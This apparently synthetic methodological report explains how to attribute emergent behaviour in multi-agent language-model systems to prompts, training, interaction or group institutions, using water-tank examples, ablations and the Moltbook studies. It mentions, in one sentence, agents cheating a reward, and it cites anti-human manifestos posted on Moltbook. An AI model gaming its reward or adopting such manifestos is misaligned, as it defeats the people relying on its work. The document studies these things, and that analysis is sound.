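# Describing emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems: causal terms, evidence and reporting standards

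## Multi-agent AI systems and the problem of explaining their behaviour

"The agents spontaneously developed a government" is a typical sentence in reports on multi-agent AI systems, which are groups of programs, each built on a language model, that exchange messages or act in the same setting. A reader learns from it what happened and, through the word "spontaneously", that nobody ordered it. What brought the government about remains open, and there are quite a few candidates:

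- The designers may have put a town hall and a voting tool into the simulated world, in which case some sort of voting was always likely.
- One agent's instructions may have told it to propose laws.
- A person may have nudged the agents during the run.
- The model's training text contains countless constitutions and minutes of meetings, so a single agent might write a charter with nobody else around.
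- The agents may have reacted to one another's proposals and ended up with something that none of them would have produced alone.
- A rule that a few agents adopted early may have stayed in a file that every later agent received.
- The observer may have counted talk about voting and called it a government.

More than one of these explanations can hold for the same run. Apart from the observer's mistake, they fall roughly into four kinds: people supplied the behaviour, a situation elicited it from the trained model, interaction between agents produced it, or the group institutionalised it.

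The sentence is invented, but published papers contain similar ones. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claims that agents "spontaneously develop the same social institutions" as human societies. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) says language-model agents have the potential to "spontaneously establish institutions". In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues report that, in a simulated town, "agents spontaneously proposed and ratified twelve governance measures" within a day.

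Akkil and colleagues also publish what that town contained before the agents acted. It had a town hall with tools for drafting proposals and voting, a 70% threshold for passing them, and a constitution under which silence or non-participation violated civic duty. One agent, Flora, had instructions in its role description to push proposals for taxes, bounties and penalties. These facts don't make "spontaneously" false, since the agents still had to write the measures and vote for them, but a reader cannot tell from the word how much of the government was set up beforehand.

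### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and generates a likely continuation. Training, first on a large amount of human writing and then on feedback about its responses, sets the network's internal numbers (its parameters), which stay fixed in ordinary use. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the text it receives, called the prompt, must contain everything it is to work with.

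A model alone is therefore not yet an agent. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it needs at least memory, which carries information from one call to the next, and tools, which let the system act. A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request, for example to send a message, search the web or transfer credits. Memory can be as simple as a text file. In Emergence World, each agent has three forms of memory: an automatic, timestamped log of events, a diary that the agent writes and rereads, and a set of labels describing its relationship with each of the other agents.

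The harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools and turns its text into actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness runs a loop. In its usual form, described in *SkVM* (2026), the agent receives a task, reasons about it in text, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again, until the task is done.

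*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) gives a compact notation for one pass through this loop. Here τ is the history of the interaction so far, and ρ is whatever persists outside the model, such as memory files and installed skills. The harness builds a context from them, c = φ(τ, ρ). The model draws an output from a probability distribution that depends on the context, y ~ M(· | c). Another harness function, ψ, then interprets y and may execute the proposed action, alter it, block it or ask for confirmation first.

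The notation shows where an explanation can go wrong. Because y is a random draw, the same context can yield different text each time, so a single run is weak evidence of what an agent tends to do. Because everything passes through φ and ψ, an agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. For example, if φ drops messages older than a day, the agent will break promises made in them, and an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour may attribute this to the model's character.

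People do not yet agree on what the harness includes. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model itself, including the prompts, the choice of model and the settings that control how random its output is. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* treats memory and skills as things outside the harness that it reads and writes. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the harness into six components, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* lists eight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the concept as still consolidating. Because "we kept the harness fixed" can therefore mean different things in different papers, a careful report names the parts it counts as the harness.

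### Contact between agents

This report follows Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), who in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* use the term "multi-agent system" only for AI systems that interact and adapt in response to one another. Ten agents running on ten computers without interacting do not meet this definition. Agents can affect one another through messages, a shared environment and shared records.

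Messages are the obvious route. One agent writes, the harness delivers the text, and it becomes part of another agent's context.

A shared environment is a setting whose state all the agents can observe or change, such as a simulated town, a market, a code repository or a common budget. Agents can affect one another through the environment without exchanging messages. In Emergence World, an agent can set fire to a building, which forces everyone out for four hours. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) points out that a short tool call can redistribute resources, or shut an agent out of production, even when the transcript contains no economic language. An observer who reads only the conversations will miss this kind of influence.

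Shared records are texts or data that remain available over time, such as a constitution, a notice board, a ledger or a common memory file. Unlike messages, they can reach agents who were absent at the time of writing, including agents added long afterwards. In practice, one component often both carries messages and stores records, as a notice board does when agents use it for conversation and nobody clears it.

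As long as nobody retrains the model during the run, all of these routes end in the context that a harness builds. An investigator with logs of the full context of every call can therefore see what each agent was given when it acted. The logs don't show which part of that context affected what the agent did.

Similar behaviour does not prove that agents communicated, because agents that run on the same model share its training and may independently make the same choice for the same reason.

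### What an observer can change and rerun

How far anyone can get in explaining a group's behaviour depends a good deal on where the group lives.

In a controlled simulation, the researcher sets nearly everything, including the model, the prompts, the tools, the rules of the world and when the run stops. The researcher can also repeat the run with one thing changed, as often as the budget allows. But tight control tends to decide the question under study in advance. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations often have just two agents in a market, with a fixed protocol for their interaction. *AI Agent Economics* takes the objection further, arguing that a simulation that assigns buyers and sellers can show how agents behave in those roles, but cannot by itself show that they would have formed economic relations without being told to.

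Van Duijn and colleagues place multi-agent systems on a spectrum from assigned roles and protocols to open-ended worlds, though even open-ended worlds contain design choices that influence the outcome. Emergence World is fairly open-ended. Its agents receive live weather, news and internet content, so the experimenters do not fully control the environment, though they can switch those feeds off to make runs more repeatable. Even then, a rerun won't exactly reproduce the original, because model outputs vary, small variations cascade from one agent to the next, and the company behind a model may retire it.

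An open platform such as Moltbook offers scale but much less control. Different people can connect agents they have configured themselves. An outside observer can collect the public posts, but will usually not have the prompts, the memory files or the identity of the models, and may be unable to tell whether a person dictated a given post. The observer also cannot rerun events on the platform with one post removed. The observer can only look for patterns in the record, compare periods before and after a change the platform happened to make, or simulate a small part of the platform, though the simulation may not match the original.

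Hammond and colleagues mention groups of agents that trade financial assets or recommend actions to military commanders, and expect others in energy management and transport. The operator of a deployed team can edit prompts, swap models and replay part of an episode in a test copy. If the harness logs every step, the operator can also reconstruct what each agent received. But the copy lacks the customers, markets and other companies' agents that took part in the original episode, and a replay can't reverse trades already made. Outsiders depend on what the operator chooses to disclose.

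So the same sentence about a government deserves different amounts of trust in these settings, even where the transcripts look alike.

### Four basic comparisons

An invented example helps clarify the terms. Six agents, numbered 1 to 6 and running the same model, draw water from one tank. The tank gains 30 litres each night and each draw takes 10, so three agents can draw water each day. The agents can see the tank's level and post on a notice board that keeps old posts. Their prompt includes the sentence "Be considerate of the others." Over ten days, exactly three agents draw water each day, and each agent draws on five days. A researcher writes that the agents spontaneously developed a rota.

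An *intervention* changes one factor on purpose while holding the others fixed, to see whether the behaviour changes. Here the researcher could delete the sentence about being considerate, keep the model, tank and board the same, and repeat the ten-day run.

An *ablation* is an intervention that removes or disables one component. Switching off the notice board would be an example. If the rota then failed to form in run after run, that would indicate that the board had some causal role in its formation.

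In an *isolated-agent baseline*, the same agents do the same task without contact with one another. Each agent would receive the usual instructions and choose its days without seeing the board, the other agents' draws or the level of the real tank. The researcher would then compare the six schedules.

A *null model* is a version of the data or system constructed, for comparison, to lack the claimed effect. The researcher could shuffle each agent's ten days separately, which keeps its five draws but removes any coordination between agents in when they draw.

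The idea behind an intervention has a long history in philosophical theories that treat a cause as, roughly, something that can be manipulated to change its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, one well-known version relied on free action, which proved a poor foundation, and the more recent formulations of Judea Pearl and James Woodward use interventions instead.

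Each comparison tests a different rival explanation. After the shuffle, each agent has an even chance of drawing on any given day. Of the 64 possible combinations, 20 have exactly three agents drawing, so exactly three agents draw on about 31% of shuffled days. In the real record, exactly three drew on all ten days. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the shuffle can't show that the agents coordinated by talking. Six copies of one model might each arrive at the rule that agents 1 to 3 draw on odd days and agents 4 to 6 on even days. The isolated-agent baseline would reveal this, because the six schedules would still fit together even though no agent had any information about the others. The tank's level has to be hidden in the baseline because an agent could infer from a low tank that others have been drawing.

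The ablation also has a weakness, because removing the board takes away both a channel for new messages and a record of old ones. Wiping the board every night would remove only the record and still let the agents talk during the day.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when several agents outperform one, the cause may be the collaboration, the protocol that coordinates it, the prompts that define the roles, or just the extra computation. Comparing a group of six agents with a single agent allowed only a sixth as many model calls is therefore weak evidence that collaboration helps.

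### What the description decides

Suppose the operator of the tank wants to end the rota, perhaps because a seventh agent has joined and never gets a turn. If the rota came from the sentence in the prompt, editing the prompt should be enough. If the model's training disposes each agent to divide things up this way, a new prompt may suppress the tendency for a while, but a lasting fix requires further training or a different model. If the rota arises from the agents' exchanges, the operator should look at who can write to whom and what each agent sees of the others' draws. If an old post on the board sustains the rota, the operator has to amend or delete the post. Replacing all six agents would not help, because the new ones would read the post and follow the same rota.

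Some remedies are also more reliable than others. Akkil and colleagues contrast an instruction in a prompt, which works only as far as the model's training makes it comply, with a software check that blocks a tool call whatever the agent writes. An operator who can't establish why the agents drain the tank can still write code that caps how much they draw. The cap stops the draining but leaves its cause in place, so the same agents may drain another resource that has no cap.

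Safety testing has the same problem. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. Such tests can detect a disposition that a model brings to every setting, but they can miss a behaviour that depends on interaction between agents, however often they are repeated.

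## What "emergent" means and the finer terms that can replace it

An operator who wants to end a rota has to know what causes it, and calling the rota "emergent" does not identify the cause. Researchers use the word in at least five ways, most inherited from philosophy and from the study of much simpler simulations. In the earlier example of six agents and their water tank, suppose the prompt also said, "Agents 1 to 3 draw on odd days, agents 4 to 6 on even days." The agents obey, and exactly three draw each day. Even in this easy case, whether the rota counts as emergent depends on which of the five meanings is used.

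### Five uses of the word

In the broadest use, a property is emergent if a whole has it and its parts lack it. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this covers far too much. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he points out that file cabinets and decks of cards would then have plenty of emergent properties, such as a deck's being in order. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrower definition, in which the property must also arise from interaction between the parts.

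*Weak emergence* is narrower. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the term for a system made of parts, with a rule D for how the parts' states change from one moment to the next. A property P of the whole system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D step by step and checking whether P appears. The external conditions include the starting state and the outcomes of any chance events, so the definition can cover agents whose outputs are drawn at random.

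Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some starting patterns are easy to predict, such as a block that never changes. Another, the five-cell R pentomino, scatters debris across the grid and ejects small travelling patterns called gliders. He knew of no way to find out whether it would keep growing except to run the game.

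Bedau insists that this depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Critics reply that a process can lack a computational shortcut without producing emergence. *Setting the Demons Loose* makes this argument, and Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the system's large-scale states be compressible, meaning roughly that a description shorter than a full listing can capture them. In practice, researchers studying language-model agents can report that they found no shortcut, but they will rarely be able to prove that none exists.

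In Chalmers's definition, a high-level phenomenon is *strongly emergent* if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He sees exactly one clear case, consciousness. Gliders in the Game of Life don't qualify, because the rules and the starting grid determine everything they do. What software agents write and do doesn't qualify either, because it is determined by the models' parameters, the harness, all outside input and the random draws together. Bedau calls a related notion, in which the whole has an irreducible influence on its parts, "uncomfortably like magic".

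Chalmers also defines weak emergence, but differently from Bedau, whom he cites. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is *unexpected* given the principles of the lower level. This makes weak emergence depend on an observer, which Bedau wanted to avoid. A paper that calls a convention "weakly emergent" could therefore be using either definition.

Surprise became an explicit test in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike behaviour in software and robots. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, set three conditions:

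- **Design:** the designer has described local interactions between components in one language, L1.
- **Observation:** an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in another language, L2.
- **Surprise:** the causal link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

A simulated ant that repaints each cell it lands on, and turns left or right according to the cell's colour, eventually builds a straight, repeating "highway". This behaviour passes the test for emergence. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls ends up following walls, but this behaviour fails the test because anyone who knows the robot's two basic behaviours can readily work out that it will follow walls.

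The fifth use concerns single models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. A follow-up study found that some of them become steady improvement when success is measured more continuously, but other researchers question how general that finding is.

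| Use of "emergent" | Does the rota written in the prompt count? |
|---|---|
| The whole has a property its parts lack | Yes. "Three agents draw each day" cannot be true of one agent. It no longer counts if the property must come from interaction, since each agent could follow the sentence alone. |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | No, if the parts are agents that obey their prompt. Who draws on day 1,000 follows from 1,000 being even. |
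| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | No. The prompt, the models and the random draws settle what every agent does. |
| Surprise to an informed observer (Ronald and colleagues) | No. An observer who knows the design has read the sentence. |
| Sudden gain with model size | Possibly. If small models ignore the sentence and a large one follows it, the rota appears abruptly as size increases. |

Whether the rota is weakly emergent depends on what counts as its parts. If the parts are the numbers inside the neural network, the rota may be weakly emergent, because nobody knows how to get from those numbers to "agent 4 waits today" without running the network. By that standard, though, nearly everything a language model writes may be weakly emergent too. Anyone who uses the term in Bedau's sense should say which level of parts they mean.

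### Surprise and "not programmed"

Simulated birds that follow three steering rules (avoid crowding, match your neighbours' heading, stay near them) will part around an obstacle and reunite behind it. According to Ronald and colleagues, this was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer is, even though the birds behave the same way, because computer graphics made the technique familiar to observers.

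Ronald and colleagues accept this consequence of their test. People are easily surprised, as Ronald and Sipper (2001) also stress, so the observer should ask how hard it still is to see how the design produces the behaviour once the initial surprise has worn off. Ronald and colleagues also suggest that researchers who treat emergence as a departure from expectations should write those expectations down first. This takes little effort, and agent researchers would benefit from doing the same. Even so, whether a forecast fails depends on the forecaster as well as the agents. Someone who has watched the same model divide up resources in fifty other simulations might have predicted the rota from the start.

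The test is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes an observer who fully knows the design. That is feasible when the design is three steering rules, but much of what determines a language model's behaviour lies in parameters that nobody can read as a set of rules. The observer therefore never fully knows the design and is easily surprised.

"Not programmed" has a similar defect, because it applies to almost everything a model produces. La Malfa and colleagues report, as a view opposed to their own, that emergent behaviours are simply complex and often surprising capabilities that nobody programmed or predicted during development. Krakauer and colleagues find a similar usage in studies that call abilities such as numerical understanding and legal reasoning emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for them. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the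 data, but they don't write the individual responses, so even a birthday poem from a single model working alone is unprogrammed in this sense.

In Chalmers's more careful version, a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. That works for an operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users, a number nobody chose. It works less well for a general-purpose model, whose developers want it to be useful for tasks they haven't thought of. It's hard to say, for example, whether a constitution written by such a model is outside their goals.

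The phrase is misleading when it is used as a causal explanation. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* concludes that social intelligence can arise "not by design, but as a consequence of interaction". But ruling out design doesn't show that interaction was the cause, because the behaviour could also come from the model's training.

### What an emergence claim has to show

Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, which replaces a mass of detail with a few summary variables, and that this shorter description must still predict what the system will do. Surprise or a sudden jump is not enough. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which predicts a flow from bulk properties without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule.

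Krakauer and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure arises from many simple parts that follow simple rules, as in physics and chemistry. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has absorbed a great deal of structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models have. Anyone claiming emergence in a knowledge-in system has to describe both the global property and the local mechanism that produces it. External behaviour alone is not enough, because extensive training may have in effect programmed the global property, in which case they would hardly call it emergent.

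Their argument concerns single models, but it also applies to the tank. The summary "Three agents draw each day, in alternating groups" is enough to predict the water level without reading the notice board, whether or not the rota comes from the prompt. Telling those cases apart requires identifying the mechanism, which means finding out what each agent read and how it responded.

La Malfa and colleagues surveyed more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour in language models, and found that only a few define clear metrics for it. Most describe the behaviour qualitatively and report the most notable instances. One of their examples is a well-known simulated society in the video game Minecraft, whose researchers ran the system for a long time and then picked out interesting behaviour. They found no systematic definition of emergence and no proper benchmarks, and they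 question whether the behaviours are emergent or just what capable general-purpose models do. Some later work measures group effects. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), for example, tests statistically whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals.

They also record the objection that biologists and economists study flocks, ant colonies and market crashes by observation, so researchers could study agents the same way. The comparison seems weaker than it looks, because language models were trained on many descriptions of towns, laws and elections. An observer of agents therefore has to rule out that they are reproducing those descriptions, which is not a concern when observing starlings.

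They propose separating phenomena that relate to the agents' objectives, such as productivity-maximising agents finding a way to cheat the reward, from phenomena beyond the system's scope, such as a different objective appearing. They suggest that this fits the distinction between weak and strong emergence, but it does so only loosely, because a new objective might still be deducible from the model's training and the prompt. Many language-model agents also have just a paragraph of instructions, with no explicit objective function to compare against.

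*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an experiment on how agents settle on shared names and gives a stricter definition of emergence for groups. In the strict sense, emergence means that global coordination results from purely local incentives. The reply also accepts looser uses, including cases where a mechanism shows the agents the collective state. The visible water level in the original tank is arguably such a mechanism, so even the rota that nobody wrote into the prompt would be emergent only in the looser sense.

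A group can meet any of these standards without cooperating. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that "emergence is cheap", since the Game of Life produces gliders from four rules and no objective. Cooperation also requires agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group. The tank agents don't get thirsty, and if none of them would gain anything from an extra draw, their rota is turn-taking but not yet cooperation.

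*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern in a simulated society does not show which candidate rule produced it. The study therefore relies on the measured effects of interventions. To use interventions this way, researchers need names for the candidate causes.

### Four labels for causes

A limited literature search found no published scale based on the labels "supplied", "elicited", "interaction-produced" and "institutionalised". They are a working vocabulary that combines distinctions various researchers already draw.

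Behaviour is *supplied* if people put it in, by writing it into code, prompts, roles, rewards or tools, or by steering the agents during the run. The test is whether anything people contributed already contains the behaviour. The rota written in the prompt is a clear example. A voting tool comes close, but it supplies only a way to pass laws, not any particular law. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research on open-ended groups as a shift from asking how agents perform within a given structure to asking what structure arises from their interactions. This shift only helps if the setup does not already contain the structure. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among agents, similarly criticises architectures that explicitly specify norm-related components. Such architectures show that agents follow norms, but provide little evidence about whether agents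 would develop any.

*Elicited* behaviour is behaviour that the model can already produce from its training and that the situation or its wording draws out. The test is whether a single agent, given the same situation but no contact with the others, would do the same. For example, if the prompt contains only "Be considerate of the others" and each isolated agent settles on a rota of odd and even days, the rota came from the model's training, although people wrote the prompt. If the prompt states the odd-even rule, an agent that follows it is not showing elicited behaviour, because the rule came from the prompt. The agent needs its training to understand the rule, but that is true of every instruction.

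*Interaction-produced* behaviour depends on agents affecting one another and is absent when the same agents act in isolation. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a small example without language models. Two agents start in separate rooms, equally far from the only door, and each must reach a target on the other side. Each agent works out its route without regard to the other. When they run together, they arrive at the door at the same moment and block each other for good. The paper expresses the general idea as

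F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where F is true if behaviour meets a specification, π is the joint behaviour of all N agents and π₁ to π_N are their individual behaviours. At the door the right-hand side is true, because each agent's own route is fine, and the left-hand side is false. The formula only registers effects that change whether the specification holds. A harmless convention that leaves both sides true would escape it.

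This label applies if the behaviour disappears when the agents can no longer affect one another. It does not apply to behaviour that only requires several agents to act at once. For example, if the harness wakes all six agents at nine o'clock and each posts a greeting, the board fills up. No agent could have filled it alone, but the label does not apply because none of them influenced another.

A pattern is *institutionalised* if the group keeps it in place through records, expectations or enforcement, so that it outlasts the agents or events that began it. The test is what would sustain the pattern if its founders left. The closest published definition is for a tag in *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-ended populations of agents, which defines institutionalisation as persistent rule systems enforced through group mechanisms. The definition used here is wider, because a record or a shared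 expectation can be enough without enforcement. A rule that persists because the designer's harness pastes it into every new agent's prompt does not qualify, since the harness sustains it rather than the group.

### A ladder or a profile

Other published classifications of emergence use different criteria. Altmann and colleagues report a four-step scale by Jochen Fromm that is based mainly on feedback. Simple emergence has no feedback from the whole to the parts, weak emergence has simple positive or negative feedback, and multiple emergence has many kinds of feedback at once. Strong emergence arises across several levels from a vast variety of states, as in the origins of life and culture. This adds a third meaning of "weak" and another of "strong". The scale also doesn't settle whether a pattern came from human input, since a designer could write a feedback loop into the prompts. The *TerraLingua*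 tags, which include hierarchy, economy, division of labour and institutionalisation, record what kind of pattern appeared, not where it came from. *Behavior is Not Enough* treats the emergence of a norm as a process with several dimensions and sets no yes-or-no threshold for it.

The four labels could form a scale from "supplied" at the bottom to "institutionalised" at the top, with each label excluding the one below it. They could also form a profile, in which one behaviour can have several labels for different aspects or periods.

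The two readings differ when a rule begins as a disposition and is later enforced. Suppose the prompt includes nothing about a rota, but each of the six agents chooses the odd-even pattern when run alone. Together they follow it from the first day. On day 20 an agent draws water out of turn, and the others post a rule that anyone who does so misses the next turn. On day 30 the operator replaces agents 4 to 6 with agents that run on a different model, which draws water every day when run alone. The new agents read the post, lose a turn or two and start following the pattern.

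The ladder now places the rota on the top step and no longer counts it as elicited. If the post and its penalty disappeared, agents 1 to 3 would probably keep to the rota, because they chose the pattern before there was any post, while the newcomers would go back to drawing daily. An operator relying on the ladder would instead expect the rota to end. A profile correctly records that the pattern is elicited in the three original agents and that the group's rule holds the other three to it.

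The ladder also fits poorly when a rule skips steps. Suppose a researcher writes the rota into the prompt, deletes the sentence after ten days and finds that the agents have posted the rota and enforce it themselves. The rota was originally supplied and is now institutionalised, and neither of the middle steps need describe where it came from.

So the profile is the better classification, though it makes it easy to apply all four labels without explaining the behaviour. Each label should name the aspect it covers, such as the content of the rule, its first appearance or its survival, and should have its own evidence. The ladder is still useful for deciding what to check first. Reading the prompt takes almost no effort and running the agents separately takes little more, so it makes sense to check for supplied and elicited behaviour before running the whole group repeatedly.

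## Supplied behaviour: what designers and users put in

Reading the prompt is the cheapest check for supplied behaviour, but people can put behaviour into a group of agents in at least six ways:

- Simulation code can fix a result directly. If the software around the water tank refuses a fourth draw each day, no more than three agents will draw, whatever they write to one another.
- Prompts can state the behaviour outright. Besides the researcher's or owner's own text, a prompt may include instructions that a platform sends to every agent.
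- Roles make some behaviour likely. A town in which one agent's role is to push for taxes, as Flora's was in Emergence World, will probably debate taxes.
- Rewards favour whatever earns them. An agent whose owner asks it to collect upvotes will tend to write what other agents upvote.
- Available actions determine what agents can do and how much effort it takes. Founding a community is less impressive if it takes a single command.
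- Live steering covers everything a person does during the run, such as telling an agent what to post, editing its memory or writing a message under its name.

The first five usually leave traces in files that a researcher can publish. Live steering leaves one only if somebody logs it.

### Imposed and emerging results

Modellers faced this problem long before language models. Many ecologists and social scientists describe their simulations in a standard format called the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which Volker Grimm and colleagues revised in 2010. Modellers who follow it should state which results arise from the individuals' behaviour and which the model's rules impose. An imposed result depends little on what the individuals do, so a rough test is to replace the agents with ones that act at random. If the software blocks a fourth daily draw, random agents won't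 exceed three either, which shows that the code imposes the limit.

This question is not quite enough for language-model agents. None of the simulated birds' steering rules mentions a flock, so it is reasonable to say that the flock arises from the birds' behaviour. A prompt, however, can describe the group result directly. The rota in the tank agents' prompt also arises from behaviour, in the sense that each agent has to read the sentence and act on it, and random agents would not reproduce it. The rota is therefore not imposed in the ODD sense, even though a person supplied it. A report on language-model agents needs to identify both the results the code imposes and those the prompts already describe.

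### An effect that came from one module

Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, traces a simulated result to a single piece of code. The study is about coupling, meaning how far agents' outputs change because the agents exchange them. At each step, every simulated agent has a probability distribution over ten categories of output. Liu measures how far this distribution is from a uniform one, in which all ten categories are equally likely. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Averaging over agents and steps gives one number per condition, which Liu divides by the same number for a baseline:

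CAF = mean divergence in the condition / mean divergence in the baseline

The Coupling Amplification Factor (CAF) is a ratio that compares outputs with a baseline of three text agents that run for ten steps without contact. A ratio above 1 means the outputs are further from uniform than in the baseline, which Liu interprets as amplified coupling. A ratio below 1 means they are closer to uniform.

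Liu varied the medium the agents used (text or images), the number of agents (three or five) and the number of steps (ten or twenty), with 30 runs per condition. The four image conditions averaged 1.40 and the three text conditions with communication averaged 0.84, which looked like a clear difference between exchanging images and exchanging text.

But the "image" setting only switched on one module, which added random noise and a shift to each agent's distribution. The simulation contained no images. Liu disabled the module and reran everything with the same random seeds and all other parameters unchanged. The image average fell to 0.87, while the text average stayed at 0.84 because text runs never used the module.

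Liu also ran the image conditions with no communication between agents. The ranges below cover the individual conditions.

| Condition | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Text, agents communicate | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Image, agents communicate | 1.36 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Image, agents isolated | 1.48 to 1.55 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

I find the last row more damaging to the original result than the ablation itself.

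With the module on, isolated agents had a higher ratio than communicating ones. Isolated agents cannot be coupled, so the high ratio was not evidence of coupling.

Liu then tested a real model, GPT-4o-mini, with computer-generated scenes as images. The ratio was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 1.73), compared with 1.02 for text. The ablation had discredited the simulation as evidence for an image effect, but it hadn't refuted the effect, because a simulation can't show whether real models have an effect that a programmer added by hand.

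The 1.72 that Liu cites in support of the simulation's prediction is weak evidence for it. Liu reports no run in which real agents saw the pictures in isolation, so the pictures may have changed each agent's answers. The real test also sorted answers into five categories, whereas the simulation used ten. The simulation's ratio for the same condition is 1.03 with five categories and 2.87 with twenty, so its original value of 1.42 depends too much on the number of categories to be a strong prediction.

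Part of the communication was also hard-coded. At every third step, the software replaced each agent's distribution with a mixture of 70% its own and 30% the group average. When Liu gave different personas to five agents running on another model, DeepSeek-Chat, the ratio fell to 0.88. Liu attributes the fall to this averaging, which pulled diverse viewpoints towards the centre. Averaging pulls any set of distributions together, even random ones, so if Liu is right, the convergence came from the code.

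### The ablation procedure and its limits

Liu turns the test into a procedure for any claim of emergent behaviour in a simulator with separable modules:

1. Identify the modules that could produce the behaviour by design.
2. Disable them, holding all random seeds, parameters and other modules fixed.
3. Measure again.
4. If the effect disappears, report it as an artefact and document the module. If it survives, report it as a candidate finding.

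Liu gives the hypothetical example of a simulation in which negative posts spread faster than positive ones. One of its modules amplifies sentiment, and its prompt template may favour negative emotion. The researcher should switch off the amplifying module before calling the difference in speed emergent.

Step 4 can wrongly label a behaviour an artefact when the module only makes it possible. Switching off the voting tool in a simulated town would end all legislation, but that would not make every law an artefact. A remedy, based on Liu's isolated runs, is to leave the module on and cut contact between the agents. If the effect still appears, the interaction was not needed, and inspecting the module's code or text can show whether it contains the effect.

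An effect that survives testing may still be supplied by the prompt or by a module that nobody suspected, so "candidate finding" is the right term for it.

Step 2 is also hard with commercial models, because researchers often can't fix the randomness in the outputs and need more than a handful of repeated runs instead. Liu first got a ratio of 3.30 for one text condition from five runs. With at least fifteen runs and tighter controls, the ratio was near 1.0, and Liu now regards the earlier figure as noise. So far, Liu has demonstrated the full procedure only in simulation.

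### Two accounts of Moltbook

Outsiders can't switch off modules on Moltbook, and they have reached very different conclusions about who was responsible for what happened there.

*Agents in the Wild* covers Moltbook's first nine days and describes governance, economies and organised religion as forming spontaneously within three to five days. Much of the evidence is keyword counts, such as 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economy, which show only that agents wrote about these subjects. There is more concrete evidence for the religion, Crustafarianism, which had 153 posts, 51 subscribers, five tenets and a lobster god called Lorb. The paper describes the agents as interacting without predefined roles. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) goes further, stating that Moltbook's interaction loop has no human users.

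In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that humans drove most of the viral stories. The paper's second version covers fourteen days, 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. It relies on the "heartbeat" in OpenClaw, the open-source harness behind the platform's agents. On Moltbook, the heartbeat wakes an agent at regular intervals of at least four hours. The agent reads the platform, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Li reasons that a person who prompts an agent directly will disturb this rhythm.

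For every agent with at least five posts, Li calculates the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Perfectly regular posting gives 0. Li classes agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with enough posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. Those 9,838 agents were about 18% of the total.

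Li then traces six viral phenomena. For each, Li finds the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, looks up the timing class of its author, and compares how common the topic was before and after an outage in early February.

| Phenomenon | Timing of first author | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
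| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The abstract of the second version attributes four of the six to accounts with irregular timing, but the results show only three. Li counts the anti-human manifestos as human-seeded because they declined steeply after the outage.

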